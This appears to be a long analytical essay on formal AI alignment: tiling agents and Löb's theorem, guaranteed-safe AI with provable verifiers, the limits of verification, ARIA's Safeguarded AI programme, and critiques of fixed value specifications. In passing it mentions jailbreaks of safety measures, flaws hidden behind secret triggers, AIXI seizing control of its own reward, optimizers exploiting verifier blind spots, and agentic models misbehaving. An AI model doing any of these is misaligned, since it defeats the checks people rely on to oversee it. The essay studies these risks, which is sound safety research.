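No action can change the value of a formula, and in that respect a mathematical goal is better than a counter. But the machine acts on an estimate of that value, which some component has to produce. If the builders in effect tell the machine to maximize this component's output, they have built another counter that the machine can change. To avoid this, they have to make the machine judge every plan, including plans to alter the component, by its present estimates. A machine that treated these estimates as evidence about the formula would have a reason to replace the component with a more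 accurate one, but it would still have to use its existing beliefs to decide which was more accurate.

### Löb's theorem

A machine that pursued QACI might create a successor straight away, since Leake expects it to use its single action to build and launch a better AI. The machine would need to be confident that the new AI would pursue the same formula. It couldn't gain that confidence by predicting everything the new AI would do, because a machine that could predict all of that would have little need for a successor.

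Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied the problem in a 2013 draft about agents that approve successors with the same goal and the same way of deciding. They called these "tiling" agents, because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the draft, Yudkowsky explained his interest in mathematical proof. Suppose every change a machine makes to itself has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of corrupting its goal. The goal then has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 changes, and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. Tests that leave a small risk each time are therefore not good enough. With a proof, the risk does not build up with each change, as long as the axioms are true.

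The trouble with proof comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that include enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof in this system, then S is true" for some sentence S, it can also prove S. A system that could prove this for every sentence could prove it for "0 = 1", and so could prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that its own proofs are trustworthy in general, only that they are for sentences it can already prove.

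Suppose an agent acts only when it has proved, in some system T, that the action is safe. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule.

1. The agent doesn't know which actions the successor will take, so it needs a general proof that all of them will be safe.
2. It knows that the successor will take an action only after proving in T that the action is safe.
3. To get from there to the safety of the action, it has to prove in T that whatever T proves about safety is true.
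4. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this about a particular action only if it can already prove that the action is safe. It would have to examine the successor's possible actions one by one, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

The agent could approve a successor that used a system weaker than T, if T could prove that the weaker system was reliable. That successor's own successor would need a still weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last.

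An agent that trusts its successors without any such reason has a different problem, which Demski and Garrabrant call the procrastination paradox. Suppose its goal requires someone to press a button once, on any day. Each day's agent expects the next day's agent to press it, so nobody ever does.

An agent can also reach wrong conclusions about its own choices through Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that must take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and whose goal is to get as much money as possible. It searches for a proof that the $5 note brings more, takes that note if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. If there were a proof of the claim "taking the $5 brings $5, and taking the $10 brings $0", the program would find it and take the $5. It would then be false that the program takes the $10, and in ordinary logic a false condition implies anything, so the claim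 would be true. Given enough time, the program can itself prove that if the claim has a proof, the claim is true. By Löb's theorem it can then prove the claim, and it takes the $5. The program makes the worse choice, even though its goal is right and every step is valid, because it is part of the world it reasons about.

The difficulty also arises for agents that don't work by searching for proofs. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie many models of agents in philosophy, computer science and game theory, become inconsistent if they allow sentences that refer to themselves. In a logic of knowledge, whatever an agent knows is true, so "if I know this, it is true" holds for every sentence. Löb's argument can then be used to prove every sentence, including the false ones. The paper offers two replacement logics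 that avoid this inconsistency.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle in some cases, but they called their extension to uncertain environments "very crude". *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers restricting the successor instead. The successor could serve only as an assistant that proves theorems, or a self-modifying machine could be barred from rewriting certain parts of its code. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined such a machine, with fixed rules for thinking and deciding and a database of beliefs that could change. The reader thought this design was flawed because the goal would make sense only in light of certain beliefs. A formal goal would be less exposed to this problem, since its meaning doesn't depend on what the machine believes.

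Another reader doubted that research on this one model would be relevant, because a self-improving AI might turn out to resemble a national economy, or a chess program that adjusts its own weights, as much as a prover of theorems. Yudkowsky replied that a first formal model is worth having even if it is wrong, because it lets researchers say exactly what it can't do. He said AIXI had been useful in this way, since it helped people state precisely their objections to it, such as that it would seize control of its own reward. His post had already defended studying such an unrealistic model by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who couldn't say how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power would be too confused about the game to build a real chess computer. The post conceded that the same might not hold for AI that modifies itself. The reader's doubt has held up in one respect,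 because developers of language models don't make them prove that an action is safe before taking it.

### Trust without proof

More recent work replaces proof with expected utility. Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that agents that reason probabilistically would tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs that some would. In the paper, an agent trusts its later self if it would not prefer to modify that self when given the chance.

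The simplest result concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once, following a version of updateless decision theory. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is "fair", meaning that the agent's success depends on how it behaves, not how it thinks. Suppose one policy has a robot rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, and another has it only pretend to, then do exactly what the rewired robot would have done. In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the robot never has a reason to prefer the real modification. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in advance never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee.

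An agent that makes each choice as it comes is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80% chance that it presses red on the other occasion, the expected value of red is $4 and that of green is only $2. So it may press red both times, although it would earn more if it could rewrite itself to press green.

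The main theorem assumes that such traps don't arise. Under several further assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. It needs to know only that it will decide by the same rule later, not what it will do. An agent needs this kind of trust in a successor, but the other assumptions are demanding. A modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't lead to further modifications. The agent must also judge the value of its best future choice as accurately as if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They expect that even an improved theorem would be "woefully unrealistic".

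*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about the chess move. It shows that a self-modification can look better to the agent than its best alternative by no more than the error in judging the future choice. If that error is at most 0.02, the agent could still expect to gain 0.01 by modifying itself, and a maximiser would do so because it acts on any advantage. To rule this out, the error would have to shrink towards zero for every possible modification as the agent learned, and the result does not guarantee this.

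A machine can copy a formula exactly to its successor and check that the copies match, whereas the successor might interpret a goal in words differently. But an exact copy doesn't ensure that the successor will pursue the formula. The theorems about trust also apply to an agent whose utility function is faulty, and such an agent would have no reason to remove the fault.

Safeguards outside the goal are less likely to last. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a quantilizer has no special reason to build its own limit on maximising into its successor. Containment, which QACI needs but its formula can't provide, is also less likely to last. If the AI's one action is to launch a better AI, it will contain that AI only if it expects containment to score higher under the user's scoring function.

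## Proving that behaviour meets a formal specification

Some safeguards don't depend on the AI's willingness to keep them. People could put a gate between the AI and the world, and open it only for actions that come with a proof that they meet a formal specification of what is acceptable. The specification could be a rule such as "lift doors never open between floors", and it doesn't need to be a formula for everything people want. The gate could be used with an AI that has almost any goal.

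Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of designs that follow this pattern. They argue that testing can miss serious flaws. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. Someone could also hide a flaw behind a secret trigger that testers have practically no chance of finding. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI in critical roles to meet the kind of standard that applies to aircraft and nuclear power stations, whose developers must justify high confidence in their safety before anyone uses them.

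### A dam and a flood wall

The design combines a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. Suppose an AI that runs a dam proposes to release 300 cubic metres of water a second for six hours. The specification allows at most a one-in-a-million chance that the river will reach the top of a 4-metre flood wall at a town downstream within the next day.

The world model predicts how the release would affect the water level at the town. The gauge there reads 1.5 metres, and every 100 cubic metres a second released adds 0.5 metres. Streams below the dam could add from 0 to 0.8 metres, and the model gives no probabilities within that range because nobody knows them. It does give a one-in-a-million chance that the gauge reading is too low by 0.2 metres or more.

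The verifier then calculates the worst case the model allows. With the streams at their highest, the river reaches 1.5 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 3.8 metres, so it can rise above the wall only if the gauge is wrong by at least 0.2 metres. The chance of failure is therefore at most one in a million, and the gate opens. A release of 400 cubic metres a second could bring the river to 4.3 metres, so the verifier would reject it, even though the streams might have added very little that day.

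Dalrymple and colleagues define the parts as functions:

m(s, a) = a set of probability distributions over what happens next, given the state *s* and the action *a*

ψ(π, m) = a number from 0 to 1, given the policy π and the world model *m*

V(π, m) = a range of possible values for ψ(π, m)

In the example, ψ (psi) would be the highest chance of a flood under any distribution in the model's set. The verifier, V, may return an exact value, an upper bound, or an estimate that improves the longer it runs. The system counts as guaranteed safe if the range V returns lies within limits that people have declared acceptable, ideally after public deliberation.

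A monitor can check the gauge readings against the model's predictions while the water flows. If the two differ, control passes to a simpler backup system. Switching the AI off is not always enough, since a self-driving car on a motorway still needs something to steer it.

The specification differs from a formal goal in that an action can satisfy it completely. Dalrymple and colleagues insist on this because the AI then has nothing to gain by optimizing harder for safety. The AI may still maximize something else, such as income from electricity, within the limits that the verifier enforces.

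### How far to trust the certificate

The verifier proves a fact about the model, and the town cares about the river. A simple inequality connects the two:

P_world(violation) ≤ P_model(violation) + *d*

Here *d* is the largest gap between the real probability of any event and the model's probability for it. The inequality holds because a violation is an event, so its real probability and the model's probability for it differ by at most *d*.

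Suppose the engineers forgot that floating logs jam under the town's bridge in one out of every hundred large releases, but got everything else right. Then *d* is 0.01, and the real chance of a flood could be as high as 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or just over 1%. That is about 10,000 times the figure on the certificate. Even if a better verifier proved that the chance in the model was one in a billion, the bound would still be just over 1%.

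The real risk may be much lower than this upper bound, since many log jams wouldn't cause a flood. But the guarantee weakens with every step, because errors accumulate. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A property proved for *n* steps then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. They suggest approving a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues.

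No proof can supply the value of *d*, because it depends on how the world behaves. Showing by trials alone, with 95% confidence, that surprises are rarer than one in a million would take about three million releases without a surprise. Engineers need fewer tests if they also use a model. For example, if two gauges fail independently, each once in a thousand readings, both fail together once in a million readings, and a few thousand tests are enough to establish the separate rates. But the engineers would then have to defend the assumption of independence, which would be false if one lightning strike could disable both gauges.

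An AI that searches hard for profitable releases will also tend to find any harmful ones that the model wrongly treats as harmless, and the verifier would approve them. A strong optimizer finds the rare errors in an imperfect score in the same way.

### The limits on checking programs

Several theorems limit what any verifier can do, even with a perfect model. The broadest concerns programs in general. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, which a journal published in 2021, derive it from Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Their argument runs as follows:

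1. Take any program T and input I, and run T on I in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone.
2. Write a second program that does this and then, if T ever stops, carries out some harmful act.
3. The second program is harmful if and only if T stops.
4. A checker that could tell, for every program, whether it was harmful could therefore tell whether T stops, which Turing showed to be impossible in general.

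The theorem shows that no checker can give the right answer for every possible program, but it does not show that any particular program is impossible to check. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The theorem rules out a verifier that never allows harm and never blocks a safe action, but not one that refuses everything it can't prove safe. The verifier at the dam followed this second rule when it refused the larger release.

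Alfonseca and colleagues reply that formal verification works only for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine meant to deal with epidemics or poverty can't be restricted in this way. This is a fair point about verifying the whole machine. But even if the AI at the dam were as general as they assume, the verifier would only have to check a flow rate and a duration.

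*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about universal procedures and classifies one form of the problem more exactly, as "co-RE-complete". Roughly, this means that a long enough search will expose any unsafe program, but no method can confirm the safety of every safe one.

A neural network of fixed size always finishes its calculation, so Turing's result doesn't apply to it directly, but proving that it meets a specification can still take too long. Many networks consist of units called ReLUs, which pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output 0. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function. But 300 units have 2^300 possible on-off patterns, or about 10^90. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether such a network can break even a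 simple linear rule, over a bounded range of inputs, is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

### Two theorems about alignment

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, applies these results to alignment and adds one about testing. The paper considers three properties that people would like a verifier to have. It is sound if it never passes a misaligned system, complete if it never rejects an aligned one, and tractable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size. Agarwal argues that a verifier can have any two of these but not all three:

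| Method | Sound | Complete | Tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers for small networks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fast methods that calculate bounds | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scores on tests | No | Only by the test's own standard | Yes |

The first theorem rules out a verifier that is sound, complete and tractable. For ordinary ReLU networks, this follows from work by Katz and colleagues, assuming that NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most experts believe. For architectures that can run any program, no sound and complete verifier exists, even a slow one. Agarwal notes that deployed language models have limited context and numerical precision, so the result about running time applies to them, not the one about impossibility.

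The second theorem is that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete over an unlimited range of inputs. The proof uses a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. The system counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 and one with a threshold of 0.06 give the same answers except on inputs between the two thresholds. If a tester tries none of those inputs, the two systems look identical, so a sound verifier has to reject both.

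This proof assumes that the verifier only asks the system questions and looks at the answers. A verifier who could open the program could read off the threshold and compare it with 0.05. The proof is a good argument against certifying a system by testing alone, but it doesn't establish the theorem as Agarwal states it, for every tractable procedure, including those that read a network's parameters.

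Methods that do read the parameters have other limits. Agarwal trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output at 0.5 or above throughout a square region, then tried to certify that it did so with interval bound propagation. This method feeds ranges of numbers through the network instead of single inputs. It never certifies a false claim, but it doesn't account for how quantities depend on one another. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, for example, it calculates that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The method certified sub-regions of up to 49% of the square but returned no verdict for those of 64% or more, where the network may still keep its output at 0.5 or above.

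### Choosing systems that have proofs

The limits on verification are worst-case results, and engineers can choose which programs to run. They can write a program together with its proof, or discard any program for which they don't find a proof. Even Großmann (2026), a critic of the hope for general guarantees, accepts in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that restricted systems and narrow properties may be easy to verify.

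Checking a proof is easy, even if finding it took enormous effort. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code. People would need to understand only those lines, so an untrusted AI could search for the proof. The group proposes using a narrow AI trained only on mathematics and computer science.

Engineers have already proved useful properties of real software. The American defence agency DARPA's HACMS programme used formally verified components such as seL4, a small program at the core of an operating system. The components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real machines, including a helicopter with people aboard. The effort of writing such proofs has risen steeply with the size of the software, which is the main reason for wanting AI to write them.

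Researchers can sometimes also prove that the algorithm a trained network has learned is correct. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a network that had learned to add. An automated method extracted the network's algorithm as Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set. The proof gives an assurance about new situations that training can't. But the talk calls this a toy example, and addition has a short, exact definition to check the code against, while nobody has such a definition for most of what a language model does.

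Proofs about software also depend on a world model, because they make assumptions about the machine that runs it. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs left out. As one remedy, they discuss verifying the hardware too, starting from simple sensors and memory chips whose behaviour follows from physics.

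Checking each action separately works better for a dam than for Orthogonal's plan. If the AI's single action is to launch a better AI, verifying that action means verifying another program, possibly a very general one. The first AI would have to design its successor so that a proof was possible, which would rule out many successors it might otherwise prefer.

### Writing down what counts as harm

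The dam's specification was easy to write because the flood wall gave a numerical limit, "below 4 metres". "Do no harm" comes with no such number, so it needs a formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues define harm using a causal model, a set of equations that show how a change in one variable affects the others. Each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1, and a default utility represents what would be normal in the circumstances. An event causes harm if its outcome is worse than the default and some alternative to the event would have led to a better outcome.

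Suppose a medical AI prescribes drug A and the patient's health ends up at 0.5, when drug B would have brought it to 0.7. If the default, meaning the health a patient can normally expect, is 0.6, the prescription harmed the patient. If the default is 0.4, it didn't, even though drug B would have been better. So someone has to decide what the default is and how much each outcome is worth. Anyone writing a formal goal faces a larger version of this task. Dalrymple and colleagues call this definition of harm only a starting point. Their scale of possible specifications ends with one that encodes everything people might want in every context, which is close to what Orthogonal hopes to get from its formula.

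Critics doubt that the world model is any easier. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* says that modelling living things well enough for such proofs would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since researchers don't yet know what all of human DNA does.

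The critics' argument is stronger against some specifications than others. Dalrymple and colleagues propose two for a DNA synthesizer. The first, an early application, is that the machine refuses every sequence on a fixed list of known pathogens. The argument barely applies here, because the verifier needs no theory of disease to prove that the machine compares each order with the list correctly. But this machine would still make a new pathogen that wasn't on the list. The second, more ambitious specification is that the machine refuses anything that could be used to make a pathogen. The argument is strong here, because the proof requires a model of how molecules cause illness.

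The defenders' main answer is that a model can be cautious instead of exact. Instead of predicting log jams, the dam's engineers can assume that a jam may happen during any release and raise the river by up to 0.5 metres. The verifier would then reject the original release, which could bring the river to 4.3 metres, and approve one of 200 cubic metres a second, which could bring it to 3.8. The town would release a third less water than it wanted, and the error that dominated the bound would disappear.

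Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people the same way. The model lists everything a pedestrian might do, rather than predicting what he will do, and the verifier checks the car's plan against the whole list. Suppose a man stands 6 metres from the car's path. If the model allows him to move at up to 3 metres a second, he needs at least 2 seconds to reach the path, so a car that can stop in 1.5 seconds may continue. If the model allows him to sprint at 6 metres a second, he could reach the path in 1 second, so the car has to slow down.

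This kind of caution makes the verifier reject too much when nobody can set sensible limits on how people might behave. A pedestrian's speed has a maximum, but there is no comparable limit on how millions of readers might respond to an argument, or traders to a forecast. A model wide enough to include every plausible response would include some disastrous ones, so the verifier would have to reject almost everything the AI wrote. A narrower model would let the verifier approve more, but it would make *d* larger. This is why the defenders' examples are more convincing for machines than for an AI that gives general advice.

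Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans would need an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. This is only partly reassuring, because a plan to seize a power station requires predicting a few things well, whereas guaranteeing safety requires ruling out every route to harm. People might also be unable to read the AI's own model. They argue more convincingly that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a written model at least lets outsiders find and dispute those assumptions.

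Developers may not confine themselves to narrow uses, even if those suffice for safety. *Formal Verification is Overrated* welcomes verified software but argues that a policy of building it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect the cost of verification to fall over time, because developers could reuse specifications and proof methods for each new system, whereas they have to repeat all the tests.

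### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public attempt at this approach named in the debate is the Safeguarded AI programme, run by the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The £59 million programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Other teams would show that it worked in areas such as electricity networks and clinical trials, with guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power and passenger aviation.

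The programme has since changed course. Dalrymple became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run it, took over as director. Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the change. AI had advanced faster than the first plan assumed, and governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. ARIA therefore cancelled the £18 million part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems, and moved the money into software tools for writing models, specifications and proofs, intended for use by ordinary commercial AI agents.

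According to *Safeguarded AI*, the web page for ARIA's programme, a planned second round of funding for physical applications will not go ahead, although existing projects continue. The first applications will be in cybersecurity. A call for proposals that closed on 1 July 2026 sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them.

Neither document reports a finished system with guaranteed behaviour in the physical world. The team on one existing project, on medicine supply, has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. It is now working with companies to build and test products. The best evidence Ammann cites for verified software under attack is HACMS, which predates the programme.

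Choosing cybersecurity makes success more likely, because software can often be specified exactly and the relevant world is mostly a computer. For the same reasons, success there would be little evidence about whether anyone can specify harm to people. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. Part of the new funding goes to tools that would help people examine both. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

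## Fixed goals among changing values and many agents

A verified system can keep meeting its specification after people no longer want what the specification describes. The same could happen with a formal goal. Even if its designers chose the right formula and a machine pursued it faithfully, people's values would still change, partly because of the machine, and other people would build machines of their own. Several critics argue that no fixed goal could stay safe under these conditions.

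### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes the most general version of this case, against any method that optimises a fixed "value-object", such as a reward function, a utility function or a list of written principles. Spizzirri combines three problems from philosophy to argue that no such method is enough for robust alignment, meaning that a system keeps the same underlying commitments as it gains abilities and tools and meets situations unlike those in its training.

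David Hume observed that facts alone never entail what anyone ought to do, a problem known as the is-ought gap. A person who prefers one of a chatbot's answers may be acting on a moral conviction, a whim or a wish to fit in. They may also have misread the answers, or be trying to influence how the chatbot behaves later. The record of the choice is the same in every case, so collecting more records doesn't help distinguish them. Developers can assume that people have a utility function and use the records to estimate it, but that assumption is already a judgement about value.

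Value pluralism is Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. Berlin did not mean that people have yet to discover the right weights. He meant that there are none to discover. Engineers can respond by scoring each value separately and rejecting only the options that do worse on every count. Suppose a company scores three policies for moderating a website:

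| Policy | Free expression | Safety | Total if expression counts for 80% | Total if both count equally | Total if expression counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 9 | 3 | 7.8 | 6 | 4.2 |
| Medium | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Strict | 3 | 9 | 4.2 | 6 | 7.8 |

The separate scores don't rule out any of the policies, but the company has to adopt one, and each policy ranks first under some choice of weights.

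Spizzirri calls the remaining problem the extended frame problem. A widely used AI changes the world, and this can change the meaning of the words people used to express their values. Suppose developers train an assistant to be transparent, meaning it explains its reasoning clearly. Later, it can give clear and convincing explanations that have little to do with how it reached its answers. "Transparent" could now mean clear or faithful, and the training does not determine which, because nobody had needed to distinguish the two.

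Each problem has a partial remedy, but Spizzirri argues that the remedies undermine one another. The company could try to learn its weights from users' choices, but those choices are only facts about what users did, and they reflect conflicting values. The meaning of the scores being weighted would also shift as AI changes what safety involves. New data would not fully solve this, because people would still be answering in the old vocabulary.

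Spizzirri concedes that this does not rule out a remedy nobody has thought of, and accepts fixed specifications for limited tools that people monitor. Spizzirri argues that the danger begins at "closure", when a specification stops responding to the process it governs, and grows with the system's ability and autonomy. Spizzirri cites experiments by Lynch and colleagues in which leading models misbehaved far more often when they had tools and could act for themselves than supervised tests had suggested. The results fit the argument, but they don't show that closure was the cause, because the models may instead have failed to learn the intended goal.

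### Proofs about competing values

Berlin's pluralism is a philosophical position that people can reject. Some related conflicts have proofs. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, applies results by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to machines that make decisions about populations. The simplest result starts from four principles, which most people find hard to give up:

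- Quality: some population of equally and very happy people is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Dominance addition: making everyone happier and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- Inequality aversion: for any happy group, there is a larger and much less happy group such that levelling everyone to a point in between would be at least as good as leaving the two groups unequal.
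- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally happy and happier than anyone in the second, the first is better.

Suppose the principles apply to these four populations, with invented numbers for welfare:

| Population | People and their welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, and a million others at 1 |
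| C | 1,001,000 people at 2 |
| D | 1,001,000 people at 3 |

B is at least as good as A by dominance addition, and C is at least as good as B by inequality aversion. D is better than C by egalitarian dominance. But A is at least as good as D by the quality principle, so A would have to be better than itself. A utility function ranks all four populations consistently, so it must violate at least one of the principles.

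Eckersley suggests making the machine uncertain about its objective, and proves how uncertain it would have to be. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four principles, so the machine's probabilities of breaking each one must add up to at least 1. At least one of those probabilities must then be 25% or higher. If the machine can declare two populations incomparable, it must do so for at least two of the four comparisons, because three definite answers would imply the wrong answer to the fourth.

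Some philosophers would give up one of the principles, most often by accepting that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a small, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into a machine while people disagree so much. A formal goal can't avoid the choice if the machine's actions affect who will exist. QACI averages over the scoring functions that the user might return, but the average still gives every action one number, which puts the actions in a complete order.

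The values of a single person can also conflict. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who must either stay in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without regarding them as equally good. If they were equally good, an extra $100 a year in one country would settle the choice, and for many people it wouldn't. A utility function can represent a preference or a tie, but not a case where the person has neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that utility functions at best approximate what people prefer. They consider the approximation reasonable for buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are willing to trade their values off against one another, but not for an AI that acts across someone's whole life.

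### Does the trap catch indirect goals?

The specification trap applies more to a written list of values than to indirect normativity, which fixes a process for finding values. QACI's formula refers to whatever the user would answer, rather than relying on a word like "transparent" that could come to mean different things. The user could answer with a plan that lets people keep revising their values. Similarly, a will could let the town council choose who gets a house each year, so the occupant could change while the text of the will stayed the same.

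Spizzirri considers a similar proposal based on constructivism, the view that moral truths are the products of a rational procedure. Engineers could encode the procedure instead of its results. Spizzirri replies that someone still has to specify the procedure, that constructivists disagree about it, and that data about behaviour can't settle the dispute. The procedure might also give different results in a world that AI had transformed. Encoding higher-level rules for resolving conflicts between values doesn't help either, because people disagree about those rules too.

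These replies are stronger against some parts of an indirect goal than others. Anyone who uses a person's reflection to guide an AI has to assume that the AI ought to follow its conclusion, and no fact about the person can prove this. But every approach needs an assumption of this kind. Spizzirri favours "open specification", in which a system forms and revises its values through continuing contact with people, and admits that this does not close the is-ought gap either. Someone would also have to choose which people the system listened to. The is-ought gap is therefore a poor reason to prefer an open specification to a fixed process.

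Pluralism is a greater difficulty, because the process must eventually produce a ranking. QACI's user could reduce the harm by giving high scores to plans that leave hard choices to the people affected, but she would still be deciding for everyone. Ku's proposal includes every adult by combining their utilities. This is not neutral, because it requires choosing how much weight to give each person, and the economist John Harsanyi's theorem on combining utilities does not determine the weights. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, the theorem shows that the AI's utility must be a weighted sum of the people's utilities if the AI and all the people obey the axioms of expected utility, the people share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers. If a dam raises one person's utility by 6 and lowers another's by 4, equal weights favour building it, while doubling the second person's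 weight does not.

The extended frame problem depends on whom the process consults. QACI's user answers during a week before the AI exists, so she can't hear from people who have lived with it, though she could use her mathematical oracle to study what their lives might be like. Christiano's later definition relies on people living under the AI's protection, who would know which new distinctions mattered. Spizzirri classes a system as closed if neither its objective nor the concepts it uses to understand values can change in response to its operation. Christiano's formula would stay the same while the judgements it refers to changed, so it is unclear whether it counts as closed.

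An indirect goal can therefore leave a great deal open to revision, but not the process itself. If the process were badly designed, an agent that protected its goal would protect the bad design. Spizzirri's alternative, "open specification", is not ready to replace indirect goals. Spizzirri accepts that critics can fairly call it a placeholder for a solution, and does not know whether people could oversee such a system without fixing its values again.

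### When the AI changes what people want

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues separate the changes in people's preferences that an AI could allow for from those it couldn't. If someone changes their mind after learning more, an AI could aim for what the person would want if better informed. But a person may also take up an art in order to learn to appreciate it, or adopt a new way of life, and their later preferences may be no better informed than their earlier ones. People's preferences also adapt to oppression and addiction. An AI needs some standard for deciding which changes to respect, and preferences alone can't provide it.

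Großmann adds that an AI's own actions may change the values by which people later judge it, and calls this performative target shift. For example, people who deal with AI systems every day may come to accept them acting more independently. The AI would then seem better aligned although it had not changed.

This kind of feedback doesn't require an intention to manipulate. Großmann describes research on predictive policing, in which software sends officers to the areas with the most recorded crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but one has 11 recorded offences and the other has 10. The software sends the only patrol to the first district, where it records one offence a day. After 100 days, the first district has 111 recorded offences and the second still has 10. Every entry is accurate, but almost all of the difference results from where the software sent the patrol.

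PreDCA and QACI prevent this by basing the goal on the past, which the AI can't change. But the goal then can't follow changes that people would welcome. Großmann notes that many people no longer accept views on gender and sexuality that were common a few decades ago. A formula that referred to a person from that time would have depended on reflection to correct those views. If the formula refers to people who live alongside the AI, their opinions can develop, but the AI gains a way to influence its own score. Designers would need to separate legitimate influence from manipulation, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is not obvious how to do that.

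Großmann considers the proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process instead of a fixed set of values. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one system of values is correct, but it leaves people to define a fair process. Supporters of indirect goals could accept that this is their task, but they would disagree about whether anyone could complete it in advance.

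### One failure in a million

Even if people agreed on a target and a system almost always met it, Großmann argues that rare failures would accumulate at scale. Suppose a system fails once in every million actions, independently each time, and takes ten million actions. The chance of at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 0.99995

So at least one failure is nearly certain, and the average number is ten. To bring the chance of any failure below 1%, the system would have to fail no more than about once in a billion actions.

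It matters a great deal whether the failures are independent. Copies of one AI share the same flaws, so a single unusual event might make 1,000 of them fail together. If the average were still ten failures, the chance of any failure during the ten million actions would be only about 1%, but 1,000 copies would fail at once. That could be much worse than ten separate failures, and earlier testing would probably have missed it.

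The calculation also does not measure how much harm a failure does. One irreversible failure might matter far more than ten badly worded emails. If people or other systems caught and repaired 99% of independent failures in time, the chance that at least one got through would fall to about 10%. Großmann accepts that many applications don't need perfect behaviour, but warns that failures can spread when systems copy themselves, and that competition may favour systems that put performance ahead of alignment.

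Orthogonal's machine takes only one action, but this may not avoid the problem. Leake expects that action to launch a better AI, which would presumably take a great many actions.

### Aligned agents in groups

Finally, Großmann claims that alignment does not carry over from individual systems to groups of them. In one of the 2026 experiments that Großmann reviews, Shen and colleagues used models trained to follow Claude's constitution and compared models working alone with organisations of several agents. The organisations' solutions achieved business goals better but followed the constitution's ethical principles less well.

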